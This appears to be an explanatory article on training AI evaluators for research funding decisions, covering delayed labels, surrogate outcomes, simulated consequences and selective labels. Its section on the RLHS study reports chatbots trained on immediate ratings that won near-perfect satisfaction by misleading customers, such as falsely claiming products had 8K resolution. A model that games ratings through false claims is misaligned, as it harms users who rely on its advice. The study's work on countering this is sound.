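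Wen and colleagues addressed this with 35 unpublished ideas from an earlier study, about half written by experts and half by a language model. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea and had recorded the result even if it failed. Pairing each idea with its baseline and removing ties left 33 pairs, and the system was right on 21 of them (63.6%). The margin of error puts its accuracy between about 47% and 80%, and someone guessing at random would get at least 21 right about 8% of the time. Wen and colleagues don't report how often the baseline won. If it won in 21 of the 33 pairs, always choosing the baseline would have done just as well.

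Mule and colleagues did not run such a test because their leaderboards list only published methods. Tong and colleagues' preprints include many papers with few citations, but all of them report finished work.

Another solution is to record every experiment as researchers run it. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had three language models propose 288 changes to programs for eight small machine-learning tasks. Half the changes were meant to improve the program's score, and the rest to look reasonable but worsen it. The researchers ran all of them and kept the 269 with usable results.

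Five models without special training then predicted each result from the code and the proposed change. Claude Opus 5.5 got the direction right for 82% of changes, and the weakest model, Kimi K3, for 69%. About 43% of the changes improved the score, so always predicting failure would have been right at most 57% of the time. Models released since Wen and colleagues' study can therefore recognize many bad ideas without training on past outcomes, at least for small programs they can read in full. The models were worse at predicting how much a change would affect the score. Opus's predictions accounted for about half of the variation in results and typically understated large effects by about 40%.

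Even a complete record needs a good outcome label. One of the most successful changes was for a task of predicting which online requests for a free pizza would succeed. It raised the score by adding the name of the person who gave the pizza, which leaked the answer because that name presumably exists only for successful requests.

*MLE-World* (2026) describes a model trained on records of program runs, including crashes and timeouts. The model predicted every crash caused by a syntax error because these errors are visible in the code, even though they caused only 8.2% of the crashes in its training data. It was worst at predicting timeouts, which depend on the size of the program's model and data.

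### New methods against their baselines

Even among published results, an evaluator may score well just by recognizing which method is new. Authors usually publish when their own method beats the baselines, and they have more reason to tune that method than the baselines.

The objection is partly valid for the leaderboard data. In Mule and colleagues' test set, the newer idea won in 55% of pairs and the older one in 21%, while both ideas came from the same year in the other 23%. A rule that always picked the newer idea and guessed once for each same-year pair would score about 67%, which is higher than GPT-5's 61.1%. The descriptions contain no dates, but a model can often infer roughly when a method appeared from the techniques used in it.

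The model trained on bare labels did rely partly on which idea was newer. It was right on 84.9% of pairs when the newer idea won and 69.7% when the older one did. But it had also learned something else, since always picking the newer idea would have got every pair wrong when the older one won. On same-year pairs, where age gives no help, it was right 65.4% of the time. That is probably a better guide than its overall accuracy of 77.1% to how it would do on a funder's proposals, which all arrive in the same year.

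Wen and colleagues found that their system's accuracy depended little on whether the newer or older idea had won. This result and the fuller descriptions of baselines make it unlikely that the system just picked each paper's own method. But the test used only published comparisons, so it can't show how the system would treat the many new ideas that lose.

### Citations as a measure of attention

A different objection to Scientific Judge is that citations measure how much attention a paper gets, not how good it is. In one example from Tong and colleagues, the judge chose a paper on an optimization algorithm over one on generating training data. Its reasons included that algorithms stay in use longer in a fast-changing field. That reasoning is sensible for predicting citations but has little to do with whether either paper is right.

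Famous authors and fashionable topics explain only part of the judge's success. Tong and colleagues tested it on 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer scientist and came from the same subfield and quarter of the year. They also tested it on 245 pairs of papers on very similar topics. Training still improved accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points for the two Qwen3 models they tested. The papers in a pair could still have had different co-authors, some of whom may have been better known than others.

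The improvement on peer-review scores is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because most of the pairs were easy to judge. They come from the top and bottom tenth of submissions to a machine-learning conference, with a median difference of 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. Reviewers' scores also reflect human approval, and reviewers may like the same fashionable topics that attract citations. The online attention scores measure attention by design. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that citations are imperfect and that some important papers get few at first.

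The judge also reads abstracts, which usually report the findings, so it evaluates finished work, whereas a funder has to decide before the work begins. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) similarly point out in *TasteVal* that most tests of research judgement, including this one, rank papers after the fact. In their own test, a model chooses experiments before knowing the results, and a separate AI agent writes and runs the code. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same scores as the best human expert on each task with less than half the computing time (a factor of 2.3, 95% range 1.15 to 4.37). Unlike a grant committee, it could learn from each result before choosing the next experiment.

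## Outcomes that arrive late

Many of the funder's recent projects have no result yet, and the funder has to decide how to label them. The simplest rule is to label a project a success if it has already succeeded and a failure otherwise, but this mislabels projects that will succeed later.

Suppose 57.5% of funded projects eventually succeed, and the delays follow an exponential distribution with an average of two years. This means that an eventual success has the same chance of appearing in any month, however long it has already taken. After one year, 1 − e^(−1/2), or 39.3%, of the eventual successes have appeared, so only 0.575 × 0.393 = 22.6% of all projects show a success. The chance that one of the others will still succeed is

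0.575 × 0.607 / (1 − 0.226) = 45%

Almost half of the "failures" are therefore wrong. The error shrinks slowly as projects age.

| Years since funding | Projects with a success so far | Chance that a project without one will still succeed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 22.6% | 45% |
| 2 | 36.3% | 33% |
| 5 | 52.8% | 10% |
| 10 | 57.1% | 1% |

This error lowers scores most in slow fields, so it can distort the funder's ranking of proposals. Suppose 57.5% of projects eventually succeed in each of two fields, but the average delay is one year in one field and four years in the other. After two years, 49.7% of projects in the fast field show a success, compared with 22.6% in the slow one. An evaluator trained on these labels would rate the fast field more than twice as highly.

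### Modelling the delay

Online advertisers have the same problem on a shorter timescale, because a shopper may click on an ad today and buy the product weeks later. Olivier Chapelle proposed an influential correction in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014). It trains two models together. One estimates f(x), the chance that a case with features x will eventually succeed. The other estimates λ(x), the rate at which successes arrive (0.5 per year if the average delay is two years). Together they give a probability for whatever the record shows:

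success after a delay of d years: f(x) × λ(x) × e^(−λ(x)d)

no success after u years: 1 − f(x) + f(x) × e^(−λ(x)u)

Training fits f and λ to make the whole record as probable as possible. For a project that hasn't succeeded yet, the second line adds the probability that it never will to the probability that it will later. For a brand-new project, this sum is 1 whatever f is, so the project doesn't affect training. After many years, the sum approaches 1 − f(x), the formula for an ordinary failure. The funder therefore doesn't have to pick a date on which an unused method becomes a failure.

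Early on, it is hard to tell whether successes are rare or just slow to arrive. If 22.6% of projects have succeeded after one year, the eventual rate could be 57.5% with an average delay of two years, or 26.2% with an average delay of six months. Only the timing of the early successes distinguishes these cases. Of about 90 successes in the first year, 51 would come in the first six months if the average delay were two years, and 66 if it were six months.

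That reasoning assumes that delays are exponential. Yoshikawa and Imai (2018), in *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction*, point out that in advertising they often aren't. The funder's delays probably aren't either, since few laboratories adopt a method before the first paper about it. Yoshikawa and Imai build a flexible delay curve from many overlapping bumps along the time axis. Their method alternates between estimating each open case's chance of a later success (the calculation that gave 45% above) and refitting both models using those chances. On real advertising data, it predicted purchases better than the exponential version. However, a flexible curve needs more data, and it can't reveal successes that take longer than anything in the file.

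### Weighting cases and correcting labels

Another approach keeps the labels as they are but changes how much each case counts. Yasui, Morishita and colleagues (2020), in *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback*, use these weights:

weight of a recorded success = 1 / (chance that an eventual success has appeared by now)

weight of a recorded failure = 1 − (chance that it will still succeed)

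For the funder's one-year-old projects, the weights are 2.54 for those that show a success and 0.55 for those that don't. If all 400 funded projects were one year old, about 91 would show a success, and their combined weight would be 230, or 57.5% of 400.

Yasui and colleagues estimate these chances by pretending that the file closed earlier than it did. The funder could take its file as it stood at the end of 2020, list the projects without a success, and see which had succeeded by 2026. A model can then learn from these examples how likely an open project is to succeed later. This assumes that nearly all successes appear within the gap between the pretend closing date and the real one, and that delays haven't changed since.

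Large weights make training erratic. If only 5% of the eventual successes in some field have appeared, each gets a weight of 20, and one lucky project can dominate what the evaluator learns about that field. Kimura and Hino (2024) note in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* that such weights give the right answer on average but are unstable in small samples. One remedy is to shrink the weights, for instance by taking their square roots, which turns 20 into about 4.5. This makes the results steadier, but they are no longer right on average.

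Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Unbiased Delayed Feedback Label Correction for Conversion Rate Prediction*, object that lowering the weight of a wrong label doesn't supply the right one. Weighting relies on similar cases that have already succeeded, and for recent cases there may be none. They instead correct the label, so that an open case counts partly as a success and partly as a failure:

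loss = −[w × ln f(x) + (1 − w) × ln(1 − f(x))]

Here w is the chance that the case will still succeed, so a one-year-old project would count as 45% success and 55% failure. Wang and colleagues prove that this weighting gives the same loss on average as the true final labels if w is correct.

They estimate w with a pretend deadline too, which reintroduces some of the original error. Suppose the pretend deadline is three years before the real one. Some projects that were one year old at the pretend deadline will succeed only after the real deadline, and the method counts them as failures. It would estimate w at about 35%, when the true figure is 45%. For a new field, the estimate also has to come from older fields, so label correction can't make up for a lack of relevant evidence.

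The benefit of such corrections varies a lot. Ktena, Myana and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction*, tested several on ads at Twitter. One simple method immediately records every ad as a failure, then adds a second copy, labelled a success, if someone clicks. If the true success rate is p, the share of successes in these records is b = p/(1 + p), so the developer can recover the true rate as b/(1 − b). In a week-long live test, this method raised revenue per thousand ad requests by 54% compared with uncorrected training, and a weighting method raised it by 55%. On a public dataset from the advertising company Criteo, however, a simple model did about as well without Chapelle's correction as with it.

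Twitter's offline training data covered 668 million ads, but the funder has only 400 projects. The copying method also assumes that cases arrive at a steady rate. If the funder doubled its number of grants last year, the new failures would enter the file at once but the matching successes would enter years later, so the estimated success rate would be too low.

### Old records or recent ones

Waiting for complete labels means training on older cases. Yasui and colleagues report that labelling about 90% of the Criteo cases correctly takes at least two weeks, and that new campaigns account for 11.3% of the traffic. At Twitter, even a five-minute delay in updating the model could do serious damage. Research changes much more slowly than advertising, but its results also take much longer. The harm from waiting therefore depends on how much the field changes during one label delay. If the funder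 trained only on projects at least five years old, the file would contain at least 92% of the eventual successes but almost nothing about research that uses current AI systems.

Recent projects are up to date but provide less evidence about the success rate, even if the funder knows the delay pattern exactly. The funder could then estimate the eventual success rate from one-year-old projects by dividing the share that have succeeded so far by 0.393, but this also magnifies the random error in that share. As a result, 100 one-year-old projects provide about as much evidence as 22 finished ones. The same number of two-year-old projects is equivalent to about 42 finished ones, and of five-year-old projects to about 83. Recent projects are therefore a useful addition when there are many of them or when the old ones no longer resemble new proposals.

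The funder can test this choice on its own past projects. Using the file as it stood in early 2021, it would train one evaluator only on the finished projects and another on all projects with corrected labels. It would then compare how accurately they forecast the outcomes of projects funded later in 2021, most of which now have results.

### Early signs in place of results

A few months after a grant starts, there are usually no successes yet, but there may be early signs, such as a preprint, shared code or a request from another laboratory. These signs can be used as surrogates, which are measures that stand in for a later outcome. Cancer researchers, for instance, use tumour size as a surrogate for survival.

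Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early signs into one number. They use an old group of cases, for which both the early signs s and the final outcome Y are known, to learn the average outcome for each combination of signs and features. They then apply that relationship to a new group that has only early signs:

index(s, x) = average Y among old cases with early signs s and features x

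estimated effect = average index with the decision − average index without it

Suppose the funder gives a random half of its new projects a software engineer and wants to know how much this raises their chance of success. In the old file, sharing code within a year is associated with a 20-point higher chance of success, and having an outside user is associated with a further 25 points. Among the new projects, the engineers raise the share with shared code by 30 points and the share with an outside user by 10. The estimated effect on eventual success is 0.30 × 20 + 0.10 × 25 = 8.5 percentage points, which the funder can calculate after one year.

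The calculation needs three assumptions. Assignment to the two groups must be random, or as good as random after accounting for the recorded features. The relationship between early signs and outcomes must be the same in the old and new groups, which Athey and colleagues call comparability. Finally, the decision must affect the outcome only through the early signs, which is called surrogacy. So among projects with the same early signs and features, those with an engineer must have the same chance of success as those without. If the engineer fixes bugs in the third year and this wins more users, the index misses that benefit.

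Surrogacy can also fail even when the early signs capture the decision's whole effect. For example, good teams may share code sooner and also be more likely to succeed for other reasons. The old file then exaggerates the effect of sharing code, because making a mediocre team share its code won't make the team any better. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a modified index for cases with such hidden common causes.

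If the funder only wants provisional labels for recent projects it has funded, it can use each project's index as the label, as long as comparability holds. It also needs surrogacy to hold when it compares different decisions, such as whether or not to give a project an engineer.

### The job-training test

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job programme for welfare recipients in California. In the late 1980s, researchers randomly assigned 5,445 people in Riverside to the programme or to a control group and followed their employment for nine years. The programme raised the average quarterly employment rate over that period by 6.4 percentage points.

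Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's long-term results and tried to estimate this figure from the early ones. They used data on 13,725 people from three other places, ignoring who had received the programme, to learn how early employment, earnings and welfare payments predict long-term employment. The table compares the index with a naive estimate, which assumes that the average effect so far will last for all nine years.

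| Quarters of data used | Naive estimate (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

After a year and a half, the index was close to the true effect, while the naive estimate was almost twice as large. The programme's effect faded, and records from the other places showed that an early job only weakly predicted later employment.

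However, the researchers could tell that six quarters were enough only because they already had the nine-year result. With one quarter of data, the index gave an effect of 1.1 points with a standard error of 0.3, or a range of roughly 0.5 to 1.7. The true effect was 6.4 points. The standard error accounts for random variation but not for the chance that the assumptions are wrong.

Athey and colleagues also checked the assumptions against the full data. With six quarters, they found no sign that surrogacy failed, but comparability did. People in Riverside worked about one percentage point less over the nine years than similar people elsewhere with the same early record. A gap that is the same for everyone cancels out when the programme group is compared with the control group, which may be why the estimate was still good. Without assuming surrogacy, the six-quarter data are consistent with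 any effect from −18.6 to 12.4 points, so they aren't enough to establish that the programme helped.

Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of surrogates that have matched long-term results in several studies. The funder would need such evidence from research projects, because a good match in job training isn't evidence that a surrogate will work for research.

### When early signs mislead

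In an experiment, Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of the usual quality rules, including those against clickbait. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report that after a month these users were more active by most measures, viewing about 0.4% more items, for example. After two years they were less active than other users. Anyone using one-month activity as a surrogate for long-term activity would have concluded that removing the rules increased it.

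YouTube saw the reverse when it lowered the ranking of videos classified as "trashy" or "tabloid-style". Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in a comparison group.

Such reversals seem to be uncommon. Sigerson and colleagues held a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, and most participants did not consider reversals a widespread problem. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. But two months is short. Platforms also tend to stop experiments early when the results look very good or very bad, so the evidence on long-term effects comes from a selected group of experiments. The experts also said reversals are more likely for changes to content quality, and quality is what the funder wants its evaluator to judge.

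An overall improvement in a surrogate can also hide harm to the people who matter most for the outcome. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) gives the example of a change that greatly increases use of a service among loyal subscribers but slightly reduces it among those about to leave, so that average use rises even though more people cancel.

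The workshop participants said that an early measurement of the target itself, such as first-week activity when the target is activity after six months, is often hard to improve on as a surrogate. They mostly judged a surrogate by whether it leads to the same decision as the long-term result. The naive estimate in the job-training test meets that standard even though it did badly in the test, because it correctly shows that the programme helped. A funder choosing between two programmes with different costs would also need to know the size of the effect.

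*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports a case where the choice of training target did affect decisions. The researchers wanted a rule for choosing which customers to target to maximize revenue over 18 months. Rules trained directly on the first one to six months of revenue did not detectably beat the company's existing practice. Rules trained on a surrogate index performed similarly to rules trained on actual 18-month revenue, although Sigerson and colleagues note that this comparison had little statistical power.

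Two of the workshop's warnings apply to research funding. A surrogate index assumes that the early signs already contain the decision's full effect, which can't be true of a decision still being carried out. If a grant runs for three years, signs from the first year can't reflect what the team does with the money in the other two. An index can also fail when people start acting on it. For example, sending users a notification every seven days raises activity on day seven without making anyone more likely to stay.

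Kallus and Mao (2020), in *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects*, write that the strong conditions on surrogates "almost always fail in practice". They instead propose observing the final outcome for some cases and using early signs to make the estimate more precise. In a simple version, the funder would follow 50 randomly chosen projects to the end and predict every project's result from early signs. If the predicted success rate averages 60% across all projects, but the 50 it followed succeed 8 percentage points less often than predicted, the funder would lower its estimate to 52%. It would still have to wait, but for far fewer projects, and the early signs would no longer have to be perfect substitutes for the final outcome. Sigerson and colleagues likewise conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment.

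### Simulating the consequences

When even the early signs of a result would come too late, a developer can simulate the result. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tried this with chatbots that give advice. In ordinary training from human feedback, people rate advice right after reading it, so they have to guess how well it will turn out, and the chatbot can raise its rating by making them too optimistic. In Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), a language model simulates what the user does with the advice and what happens next before the advice is rated.

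The main test was a simulated shop. A customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and three products to choose from. The chatbot can see the products' features, but the customer has to ask the chatbot about them before buying one product or none. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and gave the ratings. It rated the conversation either after the customer's decision (immediate feedback) or after also learning whether the purchase met the requirement (hindsight feedback).

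Liang and colleagues measured how well the customer actually did with a utility score:

- 0 if the customer buys nothing;
- −1 if the product doesn't meet the requirement;
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

A customer who pays $1,500 when a suitable television was available for $1,000 therefore gets 0.67. The table shows results for a chatbot based on Llama-2-7B, which Liang and colleagues trained both with PPO and with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Satisfaction is on a scale from −1 to 1.

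| Training | Satisfaction | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, hindsight feedback | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, hindsight feedback | 0.41 | 0.18 |

The chatbot trained on immediate feedback received almost perfect ratings, but its customers made bad purchases. In one example, it said that two televisions had 8K resolution when none did. The chatbot trained with hindsight told the customer that no option met the requirement. Hindsight removed much of the harm, but utility was still only 0.18, so the chatbot was not a very good adviser.

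Liang and colleagues then tested two chatbots based on Llama-3-8B with 200 people, 100 for each chatbot. Participants got a shopping requirement, questioned the chatbot, made a purchase decision and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

| Measure | Immediate-feedback chatbot | Hindsight chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
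| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were nearly identical, so a developer who collected only those would have seen no difference between the chatbots. The regret rate is based on whether buyers chose to return the product. But no participant had to live with a bad television, and they based their answers on a requirement they had been assigned. The study therefore shows that the chatbots affected decisions, but it doesn't show how real customers would feel months later.

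### Keeping the adviser's claims out of the simulation

The simulator has to predict what happens after the customer's decision without seeing what the chatbot said. Suppose the chatbot falsely claims that a television has 8K resolution. If the simulator's prompt includes this claim, the simulator may treat it as true and generate a satisfied customer, and training would then reward the false claim. Liang and colleagues prevent this by leaving the conversation out of the prompt, so the chatbot's words can affect the simulated outcome only by changing what the customer buys.

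The funder would need the same separation. A simulator that reads an applicant's promise that 50 laboratories will adopt a method may simulate 50 adoptions. The funder should give the simulator verified facts, such as how many laboratories own the necessary microscope.

Liang and colleagues argue that an imperfect simulator can still be useful because the chatbot's words can't cause its mistakes. They tested this by replacing the much larger simulator with the small chatbot's own underlying model. With PPO, utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far better than the −0.71 from immediate feedback.

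This is an easy test, because the outcome follows from a list of product features. The simulator has to determine whether a television has 8K resolution, while the funder's simulator would have to forecast what hundreds of scientists will do over five years. Separation also doesn't protect against a consistent error. Suppose the simulator gives robotics projects an 80% chance of success when the true figure is 40%, and correctly gives other projects 60%. An adviser trained on its simulations would learn to recommend robotics projects because the simulator overrates them, without needing to mislead anyone.

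Simulations also have to stop at some point. Liang and colleagues calculate that if each year's benefits count γ times as much as the previous year's, where γ is less than 1, stopping after N years leaves out at most γ^(N+1) of the largest possible difference between two options. With γ = 0.9, a five-year simulation could miss up to 53% of that difference, and a 20-year simulation up to 11%. This limit assumes that the simulated years are accurate, which becomes less likely the further ahead the simulation runs.

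A simulated result is itself a forecast, so it gives the funder no new evidence about which projects succeed. However, persuasive writing influences it less than it influences an immediate rating. The funder could test the simulator by running it on old proposals and comparing its forecasts with what happened, taking the same precautions against leakage as for any other evaluator.

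## Outcomes recorded only for the options that were chosen

Even if the funder waits until every project has had time to succeed or fail, it has no outcomes for the 600 proposals it declined. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes the same gap in bail records. If a judge detains a defendant, the court never learns whether they would have returned for trial. A bank has repayment records only for loans it made, and a hospital has test results only for patients a doctor chose to test. Publication bias leaves a similar gap in the research literature.

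Suppose the funder knew how each of its 1,000 proposals would have turned out with funding. The file records whether each proposal included pilot data, and half did. The committee funded exactly the applicants who interviewed well, but nobody recorded how the interviews went.

| Pilot data | Interview | Proposals | Would succeed if funded | Funded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Good | 300 | 60% | Yes |
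| Yes | Bad | 200 | 30% | No |
| No | Good | 100 | 50% | Yes |
| No | Bad | 400 | 10% | No |

The file contains 180 successes among the 300 funded projects with pilot data (60%) and 50 among the 100 without (50%). The true rates for all proposals are quite different:

with pilot data: (180 + 60) / 500 = 48%

without pilot data: (50 + 40) / 500 = 18%

So the real difference is 30 percentage points, but the file shows only 10 because, among applicants without pilot data, it contains outcomes only for the fifth who interviewed well, and they were unusually strong.

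*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) explains that a model trained on such outcomes estimates the chance of success among cases that people chose to accept. If the committee keeps interviewing applicants and uses the evaluator only on those who interview well, the recorded rates of 60% and 50% are the right figures. If the evaluator replaces the interviews, the funder needs 48% and 18%. Suppose a grant is worthwhile when the chance of success is above 40%. An evaluator trained on the file would recommend funding all 500 proposals without pilot data, and 410 of them would fail.

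Testing the evaluator on projects held back from training wouldn't reveal the mistake, because those projects passed the same interviews, so forecasts of 60% and 50% would look perfectly calibrated. Regulators face this problem too. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) notes that the EU's AI Act requires appropriate accuracy from high-risk AI systems, but that accuracy measured on recorded outcomes may be misleading for the people earlier decisions excluded.

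### Weighting projects by their chance of funding

Inverse propensity weighting is a standard correction for samples that contain too many cases of one kind and too few of another. The propensity is the probability that a case with given recorded features was accepted, and each accepted case gets this weight:

weight = 1 / propensity

If a committee funded one in four proposals of a given kind, each funded proposal counts four times, once for itself and three times for the similar proposals the committee declined.

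Suppose the file did record the interviews and the committee had funded a random quarter of the applicants who interviewed badly. It would have funded 50 of the 200 with pilot data, and about 15 would have succeeded. Counting each of those 50 proposals four times gives 60 successes among 200 proposals. Adding the 180 successes from the good interviews gives 240 out of 500, or 48%, which is correct.

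The method fails on the real file because the interviews are missing. The funder can calculate propensities only from whether a proposal had pilot data, which gives 0.6 for those that did and 0.2 for those that didn't. The weights are 1.67 and 5. But all funded projects with pilot data get the same weight, so their success rate stays at 60%, and the rate for those without pilot data stays at 50% for the same reason. Weighting changes only the overall success rate, which falls from 57.5% to 55%, still far above the true rate of 33%.

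Finding the interview records wouldn't be enough either. The committee never funded anyone who interviewed badly, so those applicants have a propensity of 0 and their weight would be 1/0, which is undefined. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that this is common when experts decide, because experts agree on the clearest cases. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for bail, so a model may have no released murder defendants to learn from.

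In *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, Chen, Li and Mao (2025) tested weighting on 10,459 home loans with known repayment outcomes. They simulated ten loan officers with different rules and hid the outcomes of the loans these officers turned down. The officers' decisions depended partly on information the models couldn't see. With weighting by the recorded features, the models were about as accurate as with no correction.

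### The range of rates the record allows

Without assuming anything about the declined proposals, the funder can still work out a range for each success rate. The rate is lowest if every declined proposal would have failed and highest if every one would have succeeded:

with pilot data: from 180/500 = 36% to (180 + 200)/500 = 76%

without pilot data: from 50/500 = 10% to (50 + 400)/500 = 90%

These are called worst-case bounds. Since they overlap, we can't tell from the file alone whether proposals with pilot data are better. More years of the same data wouldn't narrow the ranges, because the width of each range equals the share of proposals the committee declined.

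An assumption can narrow the ranges. If the funder is confident that applicants who interviewed badly would have done no better than applicants with the same pilot data who interviewed well, the upper limits fall. The ranges become 36% to 60% and 10% to 50%, which still overlap.

Chen and colleagues use such bounds to train a model that keeps its errors low in the worst case consistent with the record. In their loan experiment, this model was more accurate than one trained without any correction, and its advantage grew as the hidden information influenced the officers more. However, lenders had actually approved every loan in the data, so the experiment doesn't show how the method works on people whom real lenders reject.

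Worst-case reasoning can sometimes prove that one decision rule is better than another even though many outcomes are missing. Liu and colleagues start with an existing rule and assume that every missing outcome would have proved it right. If another rule still makes fewer errors, it is better whatever the missing outcomes really are.

For example, suppose a funder's rule is to fund a certain kind of proposal. Of 100 such proposals, it funded 90, and 70 of those failed. Even if the ten unfunded projects would all have succeeded, funding all 100 would produce 70 errors. Declining all 100 would produce at most 30, from missing the 20 known successes and the ten assumed ones, so the funder can switch to declining such proposals with confidence.

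In the funder's main file, this test rules nothing out. Among proposals with pilot data, funding them all makes 120 known errors and declining them all makes 180, but another 200 projects have no recorded outcome. If those projects would have succeeded, funding them all still makes 120 errors and declining them all makes 380. If they would have failed, funding them all makes 320 errors and declining them all makes 180.

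The full method also compares two groups of people, such as applicants of different races. When an existing rule fails the test, the method finds a single replacement that makes fewer errors for both groups without widening the gap between their acceptance rates. Liu and colleagues have proved that this works but have not yet published results from applying it to real decisions.

### Funding a random tenth of rejected proposals

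The funder can obtain the missing evidence by funding some of the proposals it would otherwise decline. Suppose it holds a lottery that funds one in ten of them. It would fund 20 of the 200 declined proposals with pilot data, of which about 6 would succeed, and 40 of the 400 without, of which about 4 would succeed. The funder set the propensity of 0.1 itself, so it knows that each lottery project should count ten times:

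with pilot data: (180 + 10 × 6) / 500 = 48%

without pilot data: (50 + 10 × 4) / 500 = 18%

The funder only has to record which projects it funded by lottery. It doesn't need a record of the interviews, because they didn't affect the draw.

These estimates are right on average, but each would typically be off by about four percentage points by chance. That is accurate enough to show that pilot data matter much more than the old record suggests. A lottery for one in twenty would cost half as much but raise the typical error to five or six points.

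The 60 lottery grants would produce about 10 successes. If the budget is fixed, they replace 60 grants to applicants who interviewed well, of which about 35 would have succeeded. The funder therefore gives up about 25 of its usual 230 successes, or 11%. Smaller grants would cost less but wouldn't show how those projects would do with full funding.

Whether a lottery is ethical depends largely on whom it could harm. In research funding, some applicants with better interviews would be turned down, and public money would go to projects the committee expects to fail. The funder can at least announce the lottery in advance. Randomly releasing defendants whom judges consider dangerous would be much harder to justify, because the possible victims never agreed to take part. Acceptance can also harm the person accepted, as when someone receives a loan they can't repay. A research funder could exclude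 unsafe proposals from the lottery, but it then wouldn't learn how they would have turned out.

### When it pays to accept a case in order to learn

A lottery gives up some successes now for better decisions later, so its value depends on how many similar decisions are still to come. Suppose the funder values a success at 0.6 and a failure at −0.4, so a grant is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 40%. The funder thinks there is a one-in-four chance that some unfamiliar kind of project succeeds 60% of the time, and that otherwise it succeeds 20% of the time. The average is 30%, so each grant loses 0.1 in expectation. Thirty trial grants would lose 3 in expectation and would almost certainly show which rate is right. If it is 60%, every later grant gains 0.2 in expectation. The chance of that is a quarter, so the expected gain from the trial is 0.05 per later grant, and the trial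 is worthwhile only if the funder expects to make more than 60 of them.

Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, works out the best policy for a stream of cases that all look alike. If later results count for less than earlier ones, the decision-maker should at first accept cases even when the estimated success rate is somewhat below the break-even point. The cutoff for acceptance rises towards the break-even point as evidence accumulates. If the estimate falls below the cutoff, the decision-maker should stop accepting cases for good, because rejected cases produce no outcomes that could change the estimate.

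The answer changes if only the average result over an endless future matters. Any temporary loss then becomes negligible, and the best policy always keeps some chance of accepting a case. A funder that cares about results over the next few decades is somewhere in between. Wei's analysis also leaves out differences between individual cases, which an evaluator is meant to judge.

In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020) used recruitment records from a large American company to study an alternative to a lottery. Their algorithm favours applicants whose chances of being hired are most uncertain, often because the company has interviewed few people like them. They estimate that it would choose interviewees who were more diverse and more likely to be hired than those the company chose. An algorithm that only predicted success from past interviews also raised the estimated hiring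 rate but selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants.

This is evidence that exploration can have smaller downsides than it seems to, but the company did not use the algorithm to choose whom to interview, so the researchers had to estimate what would have happened to people the company never interviewed. Their main outcome was whether the company hired someone, which is another decision by the company and may not reflect how well that person would do the job.

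### Comparing strict and lenient decision-makers

The funder can't go back and hold a lottery for old proposals. But if it had assigned them to panels at random, and some panels were more generous than others, an applicant's chance of funding would already have depended partly on luck.

Suppose two panels each received 1,000 proposals with the same mix as in the first table. The strict panel funded the 400 applicants who interviewed well. The lenient panel also funded its 400 applicants who interviewed well, plus a random half of those with pilot data who interviewed badly, for a total of 500 grants.

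To compare an evaluator with the strict panel, the funder takes the lenient panel's 500 projects and removes the 100 that the evaluator scores lowest. This leaves 400 projects with known outcomes, as many as the strict panel funded. In the lenient panel's record, projects with pilot data succeeded 52.5% of the time, and projects without it succeeded 50% of the time. An evaluator trained on this record would give the lowest scores to the 100 projects without pilot data. The remaining 400 include 210 successes, compared with 230 for the strict panel, so the strict panel would have chosen better with its interviews than the evaluator did.

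The evaluator outperformed the judges in a well-known study of bail decisions. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a model to predict whether defendants in New York City would commit crimes if released. They used the nearly random assignment of cases to judges to help estimate how the model's decisions would compare with the judges'. In one simulation, the model reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced the jailing rate by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

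Judges may have aims besides preventing crime in general, such as preventing violent crime or treating racial groups fairly. Kleinberg and colleagues found that the model could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities. But these results come from simulations, and judges might not follow such a model's advice.

The comparison depends on lenient and strict judges receiving similar cases. If the strict panel had received more ambitious proposals, its lower number of grants would partly reflect the proposals rather than its strictness. Researchers can also only remove people from the group a lenient judge released, not add people the judge jailed, because there is no record of what those people would have done if released. Similarly, the funder can't learn how proposals that even its most generous panel would decline would have turned out.

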